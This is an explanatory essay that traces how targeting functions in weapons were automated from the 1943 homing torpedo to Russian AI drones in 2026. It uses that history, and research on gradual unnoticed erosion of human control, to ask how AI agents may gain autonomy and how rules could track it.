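# Gradual growth of autonomy in weapons as a guide to forecasting AI agency

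## What is being compared, and what a reference class can show

Autonomy in a weapon is the ability to carry out some part of an attack without human input. Weapons have gained it since the 1940s, mostly one function at a time. Some writers now treat that history as a precedent for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step. These writers want to know whether agents will gain autonomy in jumps that people notice or in steps too small to alarm anyone. The answer matters for regulation because rule-makers sometimes postpone their strictest requirements until a system reaches some threshold, and that approach does little good if nobody notices when it does.

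### Reference classes and the outside view

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case to supply a base rate, meaning how often or how strongly some outcome occurred before. The outside view is a forecast based on the reference class rather than the details of the new case. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in the late 1970s that people planning a project think about its particulars and neglect how similar projects turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the costs of large construction projects, later turned this into a procedure in which the forecaster chooses a class wide enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, collects the outcomes, and finds where the new project falls among them.

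Suppose a city's engineers estimate from the length of the tunnel and the number of crews that a new rail line will take four years. An official looks up 20 earlier lines and finds that ten took more than one and a half times as long as planned, and that four of those took more than twice as long. The outside view, which requires no knowledge of the tunnel, then gives an even chance that the new line will take more than six years, and one chance in five that it will take more than eight.

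It is hard to draw a frequency from the weapons record. If the record is treated as the history of one technology, it is a single case. It can also be counted weapon by weapon. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, assembled a dataset of 381 military systems with autonomous functions, some of them unarmed. But these are not independent trials, because a few armed forces bought many of them for similar reasons and with similar technology. The record can therefore show that a certain pattern is possible, how long it took and what conditions went with it. To estimate a probability for AI agents from it, a forecaster has to assume that the same conditions hold. It is also disputed whether weapons belong in the reference class at all.

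### Which part of the weapon is autonomous

An attack with a modern weapon follows a series of steps called the engagement sequence, or kill chain. A sensor detects an object. A person or a computer then tracks it, identifies it as friendly or hostile, ranks it against other possible targets, decides when to fire, and attacks. For a guided weapon, attacking includes steering to the target and setting off the warhead. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) list much the same tasks in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, and they argue that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without naming the task. They compare a landmine with a toaster. Both use a very simple mechanical switch and work without a person once somebody has set them going, but their risks are very different.

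Their account of a long-range air-to-air missile shows how finely people and machines can divide the sequence. The pilot never sees the enemy aircraft, not even as a picture. A computer detects it, typically by radar, identifies it as a potential target and presents it on a display. The pilot weighs this against altitude, speed and signals from friendly aircraft, and decides whether to fire. The missile may then fly to a point in the sky, switch on its own seeker and home in on what it finds there, with no possibility of recall. A person has still decided which aircraft to attack, although machines handled the detection, identification and homing.

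Much of the legal and moral concern is about that decision, so discussions of autonomous weapons single out the "critical functions" of selecting a target and attacking it. The term comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose wording, as Boulanin and Verbruggen quote it, counts searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of selection. Boulanin and Verbruggen study "autonomy in weapon systems" rather than autonomous weapons because, they argue, a weapon may navigate on its own, which raises little concern, while humans keep close control of its targeting.

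People also use "autonomy" to mean the complexity of a machine, but Scharre and Horowitz insist that complexity varies independently of autonomy. A landmine is simple but works without an operator, whereas a fighter's pilot still chooses the targets for its complex radar and missiles. For forecasting, this means that evidence of AI systems becoming more intelligent does not yet show that they are becoming more autonomous, because somebody also has to hand over the task.

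For the human share in a task, writers use the image of a loop:

- **In the loop:** a person must approve each attack.
- **On the loop:** the weapon proceeds by itself and a person can only veto.
- **Out of the loop:** a person has no part in the attack after activation.

Scharre and Horowitz point out that defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles act so fast that the human supervisor may be unable to veto a mistaken shot and can only stop the next one. A weapon can also move between categories. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe "sliding autonomy", in which a system switches back and forth between modes depending on the mission, the surroundings and the rules in force.

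The loop terms appear more in commentary than in official policy. According to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in US defence policy, which was then based on a 2012 text. The current text is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, the system can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the department had dropped the word "human" before "operator", but this makes no practical difference because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

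Under the US definition, weapons with a person on the loop count as autonomous, because the possibility of a veto does not change what the weapon can do without further input. The department also counts a person as "selecting" a target only if they choose an individual object or a specific group. An officer who sends a weapon against a particular formation of tanks has selected the target, but one who sends it to find any tank of a given model has not, so the weapon that carries out the second order is autonomous.

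*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most commonly cited definition, though it has never bound other states. The US Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) reports that the expert group meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has since settled on wording for these weapons that is largely similar to the US definition.

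Lundgren and Wood contrast this "standard" view with a "demanding" one. Their example of the demanding view is a 2017 British doctrine that called systems autonomous only if they could understand "higher-level intent and direction". In it, the Ministry of Defence said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The standard view includes missile interceptors that have existed for decades, and even landmines. Scharre and Horowitz argued in 2015 that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons must be mistaken, because autonomous weapons generally do not exist yet. Lundgren and Wood reply that a definition should not settle in advance whether autonomous weapons exist.

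For anyone using the record to forecast, Lundgren and Wood have the stronger position. If a definition excludes everything built so far, the first weapon to meet it will seem to arrive suddenly, however gradually engineers worked towards it. The broad definition dates the arrival so early that all the later changes, which may be the important ones, happen in weapons already classed as autonomous. Tracking the separate functions over time avoids both problems.

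### Capability, permission and use

Even for a single function, a system's autonomy can mean three things: what it can do alone (capability), what its operators allow it to do alone (permission), and what it actually does alone (use). For example, a missile-defence system may be able to run the whole engagement sequence, but its crew may have orders to let it do so only during a mass attack. If no such attack comes, the system may never run the whole sequence alone.

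Public sources often don't distinguish between what a weapon can do and what it is allowed to do. Scharre and Horowitz found some reports that a South Korean sentry gun could fire on people without approval, and others that a person had to authorise each shot. One set of reports may be wrong, or some may describe what the gun can do and others the rules for using it.

Directive 3000.09 shows how permission works as a separate layer. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapon systems before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. Exemptions include supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks by objects such as missiles. The department's definitions, however, mix the layers. They define an autonomous weapon by capability, as one that *can* select targets, but a semi-autonomous weapon by permission, as one *intended*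 to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A homing missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous because pilots follow tactics meant to ensure that only the chosen aircraft is in view when the seeker activates. If a pilot fires the same missile into an area where something hostile might appear, the missile selects the target, even though its hardware is unchanged.

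Capability, permission and use can grow at different rates. Engineers usually need years to extend what a system can do, while a commander can widen what it is permitted to do in an afternoon. Use tends to depend on habit and need. It can also exceed both permission and capability, because crews sometimes break rules and people sometimes leave a machine alone with a job it does badly. An operator who approves every proposed target within a second is barely involved in the decision, even if the operator is formally in the loop.

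This carries over to AI agents with some adjustment. The textbook sense of "agent" is too broad to help. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whom Boulanin and Verbruggen quote, apply the word to anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which includes people and thermostats. An AI agent in the narrower sense follows its own sequence, in which it breaks a goal into steps, chooses a tool for each, acts, checks the result and decides whether to go on. A programmer who approves every command is in the loop. One who watches the commands run and can stop them is on the loop, and one who only reads the outcome the next morning is out of the loop.

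Imagine a coding agent that can finish a task that would take a skilled engineer a full day. The company that runs it lets it edit files but not release software to customers, and its cautious engineers give it only chores of an hour or so. A better model would increase the agent's capability without changing its permissions or how the engineers use it. The company could expand its permissions overnight by changing a setting. As the engineers came to trust it, they would give it longer tasks without any announcement. A forecast that AI agents "will become more autonomous" could refer to a change in capability, permission or use, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

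The comparison is weaker in one respect, which is that an AI agent's work has no fixed end. Most parties roughly agree on which functions of a weapon are critical, because the sequence ends in a strike. For an AI agent, sending a payment, deleting records or publishing a program might each be the critical step, depending on the job. In military use, though, weapons and AI agents are starting to overlap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive, proposes to count as an autonomous weapon system any agent that can select and engage targets on its own, including software that only gives orders to drones.

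### Jumps, and whether anyone sees them

A discontinuity is a jump above a past trend, and its size is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that arrived early. For example, if a quantity has risen by 2 units a year and then gains 30 in a single year, it is 28 units above trend, or 28 ÷ 2 = 14 years ahead. If the earlier rate had been 10 units a year, the same gain would have put it only 20 units above trend, or two years ahead. The size of a discontinuity therefore depends on the earlier rate as well as the gain.

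When a quantity grows exponentially, a forecaster can measure a jump by counting doublings. If the quantity has doubled every year and then grows eightfold in one year, it has made three years' progress in one and is two years ahead of the trend. A forecaster who fitted a straight line to the same history would report a much larger jump, so forecasters have to state which trend they assumed. They also have to state what they measured, because an order that moves a whole class of weapons from having a human in the loop to having a human on the loop is a large jump in permitted autonomy but would not appear on a chart of capability.

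People often claim both that autonomy in weapons grew smoothly and that it grew unnoticed, but these are separate claims. Smooth change can be public, as when the price of solar panels fell over decades while analysts published the figures each year. A secret weapons programme can also produce an enormous jump that no outsider hears about until later. To test whether growth was smooth, a researcher needs a series of measurements, such as the range at which a seeker can pick out a target or the number of countries operating a given kind of system. Testing whether people noticed requires records of their attention, such as parliamentary debates, press coverage, protests and treaty talks.

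Scharre and Horowitz supply a little of the second kind. Writing in 2015, they dated the use of autonomy in military systems back more than seventy years and counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that could engage targets under supervision, but placed the surge of public commentary in only "the past several years". States held their first CCW discussions of autonomous weapons in May 2014. This long delay is consistent with small steps escaping attention. It is equally consistent with people seeing the earlier steps and not minding them, since the supervised systems in that count were shooting at missiles, rockets and aircraft to protect crews and bases. We cannot tell from the silence alone which explanation is right, and the difference matters because the first calls for better monitoring and the second for an argument about what ought to worry people.

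The same distinction applies to two ways of writing rules for AI. A threshold rule imposes duties only once a system reaches a stated level of capability, so it depends on somebody measuring capability and noticing in time that the system has reached that level. A present-practice rule applies to systems as people now use them, whatever their capability.

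## How targeting was automated, from 1943 to 2026

Engineers first automated the last step of an attack, steering the weapon to a target a person had already chosen. Over the next four decades they automated the other steps, and by the early 1980s a few weapons could run the whole engagement sequence against submarines, missiles or aircraft. Armed forces were much slower to let weapons search for targets on land. Several countries developed weapons that could do this and then gave them up. The table lists the main systems and the tasks left to people.

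| System | Date | What the machine did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mk-24 torpedo | 1943 | Homed on a submarine's noise | Found the submarine and dropped the torpedo |
| Bat glide bomb | 1945 | Homed on a ship by radar | Chose the ship and released the bomb |
| SAGE network | Late 1950s | Turned radar reports into tracks and showed which defences were in range | Ordered the attack |
| Sidewinder missile | 1958 | Homed on an aircraft's heat | Chose the aircraft and fired |
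| CAPTOR mine | 1979 | Detected, classified and attacked submarines | Chose the site and activated the mine |
| Phalanx gun | 1980 | Ran the whole sequence against incoming missiles | Switched it on, supervised, could stop it |
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | Early 1980s | Searched for a ship around an estimated position | Supplied the estimate and fired |
| Patriot and Aegis | 1980s | Could run the whole sequence in automatic mode | Chose the mode, supervised, could override |
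| Harpy | Around 1990 | Searched an area for radars and attacked them | Chose the area and the kind of signal |
| LOCAAS | 1990–2007, never fielded | Searched an area for missile launchers and attacked them | Would have chosen the area and the target types |
| CBU-105 | 1999 | Picked out single vehicles in a group | Chose the group |
| Harop | In combat by 2016 | Flew to an area, then tracked the chosen target and dived on it | Chose the target on video, could abort |
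| Small drones with terminal guidance | 2020s | Steer the last stretch to the target | Find and choose the target |
| V2U | 2025 | Reportedly searches for and selects targets | Launch it; any later role is in dispute |

### Homing weapons and air-defence networks

The Mk-24 torpedo, nicknamed Fido, entered combat in May 1943. An aircraft dropped it near a German submarine, and it steered towards the noise its underwater microphones picked up. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, calls it the first mass-produced American weapon to automate part of an engagement in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Work was arguing that autonomy in weapons has proved safe when commanders use it carefully. This may have influenced his history, though he covers abandoned programmes as well as successful ones.

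The Bat, a glide bomb that homed on ships by radar, followed in 1945, and pilots first fired the heat-seeking Sidewinder missile in combat in 1958. With all three weapons, the crew chose which submarine, ship or aircraft to attack, and the weapon guided itself only after release. Half the bombs American crews dropped on Germany landed more than 3,300 feet from the target, according to Work. A homing weapon was much more likely to hit the target its crew had chosen, so it arguably gave them more control over the result even though they no longer steered it.

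In air defence, automation began nearer the start of the sequence, because crews could not track so many fast aircraft by hand. During the Second World War, Bell Laboratories and the Radiation Laboratory at MIT invented the Mark 56, which Boulanin and Verbruggen count as the first automatic air-defence system. They add that radars and computers have improved greatly since, but that the operating principle has stayed the same.

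Japanese suicide attacks off Okinawa in 1945, and then the threat of atomic bombing, pushed the United States to automate targeting further. From the late 1950s, a computer network called SAGE directed air defence for the whole country. It combined reports from radars around the edges of the continent to track approaching aircraft, and showed operators which defences could reach them. The operators then ordered the attack. A later version of SAGE could send updates directly to the weapons, which reduced the human role without introducing a new weapon.

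### Whole engagements without a person

CAPTOR, a mine the US Navy fielded in 1979, was a torpedo inside a capsule anchored in deep water. Once active, it listened with sonar for hostile submarines, ignored surface ships, and released the torpedo when it detected a match. People chose the site and switched the mine on but had no part in what happened afterwards. Humans were therefore out of the loop more than thirty years before diplomats began to discuss autonomous weapons. The risk of a mistaken attack was extremely low, according to Work, because there was nothing civilian at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

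Missile defences were also automated, because people could not react in time. From 1978 some tanks carried systems that detect an incoming rocket and shoot it down in a fraction of a second. The United States pioneered this technology but had still not adopted it by 2017, partly because of the danger to civilians and friendly soldiers nearby.

Phalanx, a radar-controlled gun that the US Navy introduced in 1980, does a similar job for ships. To identify a missile, its computer checks only whether an object is getting closer, whether its path leads to the ship and how fast it is moving. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume crews normally leave such last-ditch guns to fire by themselves under supervision, although navies publish little about their rules.

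Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, and Aegis, the Navy's equivalent for ships, also date from the 1980s. They engage at longer range, which leaves time to keep the operator in the loop. They also have an automatic mode for raids too large for people to handle, which moves the operator onto the loop. Crews can take back control quickly, Work stresses, and this matters when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, Aegis is meant to fire fully automatically only in self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. For about four decades, then, ships' crews have had a machine that can run the whole sequence, but permission to use it that way has stayed narrow. Human supervision has not prevented fatal mistakes, some of them made by crews who misread a correct display.

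The Tomahawk anti-ship missile extended autonomous search from defence to attack. The Navy fielded it in the early 1980s for use against ships far beyond the horizon. A crew fired it along a bearing to an estimated range. If it found nothing there, it searched by radar the whole area that the ship could have reached since launch. After half an hour, a ship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. The larger the area, the more likely the missile was to find a ship other than the one the crew intended to hit.

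The Navy never used this missile in combat and later took it out of service. Work does not say why, so the case is poor evidence that worry about autonomy was the cause. It does show that a navy can field a weapon with more autonomy and later do without it.

### Searching for targets on land

Israel built the first successful weapon that searched for targets over land. In its 1982 war in Lebanon, it had destroyed air defences with decoy drones and missiles that homed on radar signals. In the late 1980s its engineers combined the two ideas in the Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The Harpy searches for radio signals on frequencies its operators have specified beforehand. Because a working radar can be located by its transmissions, the designers did not have to solve the much harder problem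 of recognising objects by sight. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) reports that the manufacturer advertises the Harpy as fully autonomous, and that its users include Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey.

In the 1991 Gulf War, mobile missile launchers hid, fired and moved off before American aircraft could strike them. The United States then developed the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, which could fly up to 70 miles, search a "kill box" of 62 square miles, and attack anything whose signature matched one in a stored library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Work writes that Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially if the search covered more ground or lasted longer. A data link would have let a person check each target, but it would have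 raised the price and the enemy could have interfered with it.

Boulanin and Verbruggen date the LOCAAS programme from 1990 to 2007 and attribute its end to technical problems and cost, as well as the controversy over autonomous targeting. They also relay a report that the US Air Force was reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times. Their account is mostly compatible with Work's, since the obvious remedy for the lack of control was expensive. But Work uses LOCAAS as his main evidence that the American military gives up weapons it considers too risky, and a cancellation with several causes supports that claim less strongly than he suggests.

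The US Air Force deployed the CBU-105 in 1999. This bomb glides over a group of vehicles and releases 40 small projectiles called skeets, each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to pick out an armoured vehicle and attack it with no further human input. American forces used it during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with what Work calls devastating effect. Much as LOCAAS would have done, its software matched an object on the ground to a type of target and attacked. But a person had already chosen the group of vehicles, which is why the Pentagon classes the CBU-105 as semi-autonomous. The skeets also covered an area of only about 1,500 by 500 feet, or 17 acres, compared with nearly 40,000 acres for a LOCAAS kill box. The smaller area probably did as much to make the weapon acceptable, because a commander can know fairly well what is on 17 acres but not on 40,000.

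Germany's Taifun and Britain's BLADE, both loitering weapons designed to attack without an operator, also never got beyond research and development. The US Army planned to load one of its long-range missiles with six submunitions that would search for armoured vehicles, but never fielded that version. These cancellations slowed the spread of such weapons less than one might expect, because Israel continued its work on them. Boulanin and Verbruggen observe that Israel came to dominate the export market because the other three countries had withdrawn.

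Not every such weapon failed. Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of one guided missile in service that chose its own targets when they published their survey in 2017, the British Dual-Mode Brimstone. Its operator checks whether civilians or friendly forces are in an area before assigning it to the missile. The missile then searches the area for armoured vehicles, reportedly rejecting cars, buses and buildings.

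Sometimes people took back a decision that engineers had automated. The Harop, which Israel developed from the Harpy, has a camera and a two-way data link. The added sensors let it attack many kinds of target besides radars, and the operator chooses the target on a video screen and can call off the dive. Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in April 2016, reportedly with an operator approving the attacks. Boulanin and Verbruggen list it among the few loitering weapons that can also attack without an operator, but the manufacturer markets it as having a person in the loop. Watts and Bode caution that published features do not show what armed forces have actually put into use.

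DODAAM designed the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun from 2010, to detect, warn and shoot people without an operator. Prospective buyers feared that it would make mistakes, so at their request the company added a mode in which an operator has to enter a password and give the order to fire. DODAAM later said that all its customers used that mode.

After the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the typical loitering munition was also less autonomous than the Harpy had been. The new models were small, some light enough for a soldier's backpack, and operators flew nearly all of them by remote control. Looking only at the most autonomous weapon available in each decade would miss this, because the weapons armies bought in quantity had a person at the controls.

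### Cheap drones in Ukraine

In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. It also estimates that a single strike by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies by watching video from its camera, takes three to six people. If jamming, terrain or distance breaks the radio connection, the drone usually drifts off or crashes. Developers have responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot chooses a target on the screen and software steers the drone over the last stretch, even if the signal is lost.

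This is close to the 1943 arrangement, but on a machine cheap enough to use by the hundred thousand. Some of the techniques that seem new are decades old. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a November 2026 Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, notes that Tomahawk missiles already navigated by comparing camera images with stored ones in the 1980s.

Software on Ukrainian drones also helps to recognise targets, which is an earlier step in the targeting sequence. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukrainian systems use AI for recognition, tracking and navigation, but typically do not find, select and attack a target on their own. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* similarly argued in June 2025 that Russian and Ukrainian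 drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify a target or to adapt the software to unfamiliar surroundings.

Customers have also been reluctant to give up human authorisation. The American company Fortem makes DroneHunter, a drone that Ukraine uses in the war to chase other drones and catch them in a net. It flies, pursues and captures its targets automatically, but a person authorises each hunt. A founder of the company told Undark, in *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?*, that "without exception, our customers want a human in that loop".

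### Whether Russia has fielded a fully autonomous drone

It is hard for outsiders to prove that no person was involved in choosing a target. A United Nations report described a drone that may have attacked militia fighters in Libya in 2020 without an operator's direction, and Undark explains that the case is still unresolved for this reason. Investigators face the same difficulty with the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that Ukrainian military intelligence described in June 2025.

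CSIS contradicts itself about this drone in *Defining Autonomy*. It first writes that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" ("edge" means on board the drone itself) and that Russia has come closest with its "fully autonomous V2U". It later warns that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

The two statements partly rest on different standards. CSIS uses "genuine" autonomy for a drone that can take a goal, plan its own route, find and identify the target and choose how to strike it. The Pentagon's definition does not require a weapon to plan its mission, so a drone could meet it and still fall short of CSIS's standard, as the Harpy did decades ago. A separate CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, more cautiously concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat, and describes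 the result as independence in a limited set of tasks at the front, short of "comprehensive autonomy".

For the V2U, that study relies on three kinds of evidence. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted drones found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but not the communication equipment an operator would need to control them. The drones also appeared to choose targets independently and to coordinate with one another in flight. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) adds the intelligence service's statement that the V2U can search for and select targets using AI, and reports of its use in groups of up to about six.

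The missing equipment is good evidence that nobody could steer or stop the drone after launch. But it does not show that the drone selected a target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates does not need an operator either. The case for target selection depends on the software and the observed behaviour, which are much harder for outsiders to verify.

More direct evidence came from a strike on 6 July 2026 by a different drone, a new version of the cheap, winged Molniya. The strike killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), drawing on a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone hit a wall and that the debris killed them. Ukrainian investigators who examined this wreck and others believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Katola's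 *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that they could read the object-recognition software because it was unencrypted.

News outlets differed on how much the drone did on its own. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes it as "guided entirely" by an experimental AI system. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators directed it first. If they sent it to a general area and software chose the target there, it was an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, though people had still decided roughly where it would strike. The Insider's headline may also be wrong to call these deaths the first, since the CSIS study of Russia mentions civilian casualties from the V2U.

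In late August 2026 Russia's deputy defence minister, Yunus-bek Yevkurov, said Russia was giving special attention to AI modules that find and strike targets by themselves, according to Sputnik's *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026). A week later RT, another Russian state outlet, published Скубей's *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (2026). It quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, as saying that Russia has overtaken Ukraine with the V2U and the new Molniya, and that Ukraine does not yet use such technology on a large scale.

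Each government has reasons to exaggerate. Ukraine wants support and to show that Russian weapons endanger civilians, while Russia wants to look advanced. But they agree on the main point and the wreckage supports it, so Russia has very probably used drones that select their own targets, at least experimentally. Nobody outside the Russian military seems to know how many of these drones there are, or how often they attack something their operators did not intend. CSIS's statement that no one has fielded full autonomy can be true only under its stricter standard, which also requires a drone to plan the mission.

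### Software that proposes targets

Other recent automation happens far from the weapon, in software that sorts information and suggests what to attack. SAGE did this for aircraft in the 1950s. Newer systems do it for targets on the ground, including individual people, and use many more sources of data.

Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made to show soldiers in the Donbas what was in front of them. According to CSIS, it grew one application at a time, adding tools to keep drones out of each other's way, tell friend from foe, and analyse live video with AI. It now coordinates about 400 types of drone. The American counterpart, Maven Smart System, gathers intelligence and supports targeting, and the Pentagon made it a formal long-term programme in March 2026. CSIS expects such software to eventually take over decisions across the whole targeting sequence, but people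 still give the order to attack in both systems.

An investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israeli forces in Gaza have used a system called Lavender to pick out people as targets from patterns in their behaviour, with "little human oversight". The Israeli military has disputed this, saying that the system is only a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the investigation is right, Lavender took over much of the selection of targets, while people still formally approved them and carried out the attacks. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon covers the Harpy, which attacks radars, but would not cover Lavender, because an operator approves each target. A record that follows only autonomous weapons would leave out what may be the most consequential transfer of targeting work so far.

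### A command for autonomous warfare

The United States is reorganising its forces around unmanned weapons. Late in 2025 the Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group with a $225 million budget, and for the 2027 fiscal year it requested about $54 billion, 240 times as much. In April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised a subordinate command for autonomous warfare. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reported that by 30 September the plan had become a full combatant command, the military's twelfth.

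The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for a commander to be nominated by 7 January 2027 and for an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces quickly and in large numbers. The mission statement does not specify how many of those machines will choose their own targets, and many of the drones the Pentagon is buying could just as well have a pilot.

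## The view that autonomy grows in small steps that pass unnoticed

The Pentagon can extend the autonomy of its new unmanned forces one purchase or software update at a time, without deciding all at once how much targeting they will do alone. Ingvild Bode, Tom Watts and Hendrik Huelss, who study international relations, argue that autonomy in weapons has mostly grown in this way. In their account, each change is too small and too reasonable to start a public debate, but together the changes have left some operators with decisions they cannot really make. If AI agents follow the same pattern, there will be no obvious moment to act.

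### How a new arrangement becomes normal

The argument starts with the growing speed of attacks. During the Second World War, gunners on American ships still tracked enemy aircraft by hand, although their gunsights automatically corrected for how far the target would move before the shot arrived. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles then left less time to decide. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) recounts that Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying missiles in 1967, and that the attack increased navies' fears that their defences reacted too slowly.

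A navy that cannot make its sailors faster can hand one of their tasks to a machine. It may automate tracking first, then identification and the timing of the shot. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, stresses that armed forces have delegated mental work such as recognising targets, as well as physical work such as aiming.

The operator then watches a machine do the task and may have nothing useful to do for hours. When something goes wrong, the operator has seconds to understand it, often with less practice than a predecessor who did the job by hand every day. Bode adds that operators may misunderstand what the machine is doing because the systems are so complex.

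After a few years this arrangement seems normal. Bode and Huelss define a norm as a shared understanding of what is appropriate, and argue that norms can grow out of what armed forces do, without any treaty or public discussion. Their article *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018) distinguishes fundamental norms from procedural ones. Roughly, a fundamental norm might be that people must control the use of force, while a procedural norm sets how much an operator must do for that to count as control. A government can keep affirming the principle of human control while its everyday procedures gradually reduce that control.

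Since 1987, for example, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences use lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot air-defence system on and off for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that officials consider such requirements met even with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

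People then judge the next change against the new normal. Suppose that operators originally had 60 seconds to stop an attack, and that each upgrade cut the remaining time by a third. They would have 40 seconds after the first upgrade, about 27 after the second, and about five after the sixth. An official who compared each version only with the previous one would not notice that the time had fallen from a minute to five seconds.

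These small steps are also hard to reverse. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode points out that engineers settle much of the operator's role at the design stage, and that there are limits to what anyone can change once a system is in use. Hawley describes the same problem in military purchasing, where most of the serious testing happens when development is nearly finished.

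On this view, one reason nobody objects is that people's attention is elsewhere. Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, complain that talk of humanoid killer robots distracts from what existing weapons do. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, similarly complains that diplomats discuss autonomous weapons as a future problem.

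Even some opponents of autonomous weapons accept existing systems. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, supports a standard called meaningful human control. Its definition is disputed, but it usually means that a person must understand and judge a particular use of force and be able to stop it. In 2020 the campaign wrote that the ship-defence gun Phalanx and the Israeli rocket interceptor Iron Dome seemed to meet this standard.

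Bode and Watts think the campaign's acceptance of these systems shows how far ideas of acceptable control have shifted. But the campaign's stated reasons were that the systems shoot at munitions and not at people, that they work within tight limits, and that a person can override them. Someone who had never seen an automated weapon might find those reasons persuasive. The campaign's acceptance therefore does not by itself show that habit has dulled anyone's judgement, and whether the override works matters more.

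### What the study of 28 air-defence systems measured

Bode and Watts chose air defence because it has some of the oldest and most widespread automation of any weapon type. They catalogued 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are close-in weapons like Phalanx, which protect a ship or base at ranges up to about 15 kilometres, another eleven defend a wider area, and six are built to stop ballistic missiles. For each system they gathered what manufacturers, defence ministries, think tanks and journalists had published about its automated functions. They also followed upgrades to see whether the human role shrank.

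Public sources do not record how much control an operator has, so the catalogue uses two proxies. One is response time, from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. The other is the number of targets a system can track and engage at once. Five of the close-in weapons reportedly respond in about six seconds. Russia's longer-range S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage 36 targets at once.

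Bode and Watts set these figures against three conditions for meaningful control:

- The operator understands how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses.
- The operator knows enough about the situation around the target.
- The operator is able to question the machine's choice and does not simply trust it.

The operator must also be able to call off the attack. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate properly in six seconds, and conclude that control over some targeting decisions has become "meaningless". They find that armed forces have generally handed decisions to machines "in strides rather than in giant leaps".

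Bode and Watts acknowledge the weaknesses of their evidence. Much of the technical information is secret, and the meaning of "autonomous" varies between brochures. Companies may exaggerate a system's abilities to customers and play them down in public. Bode later gave the example of the Turkish company STM, which had advertised its Kargu-2 drone as having "both autonomous and manual modes". After the UN report on Libya described the drone as an autonomous weapon, the company insisted that an operator fully controlled its missions. Bode and Watts left some systems out of the catalogue because they found too little information, and they ask readers to treat the entries as indicative.

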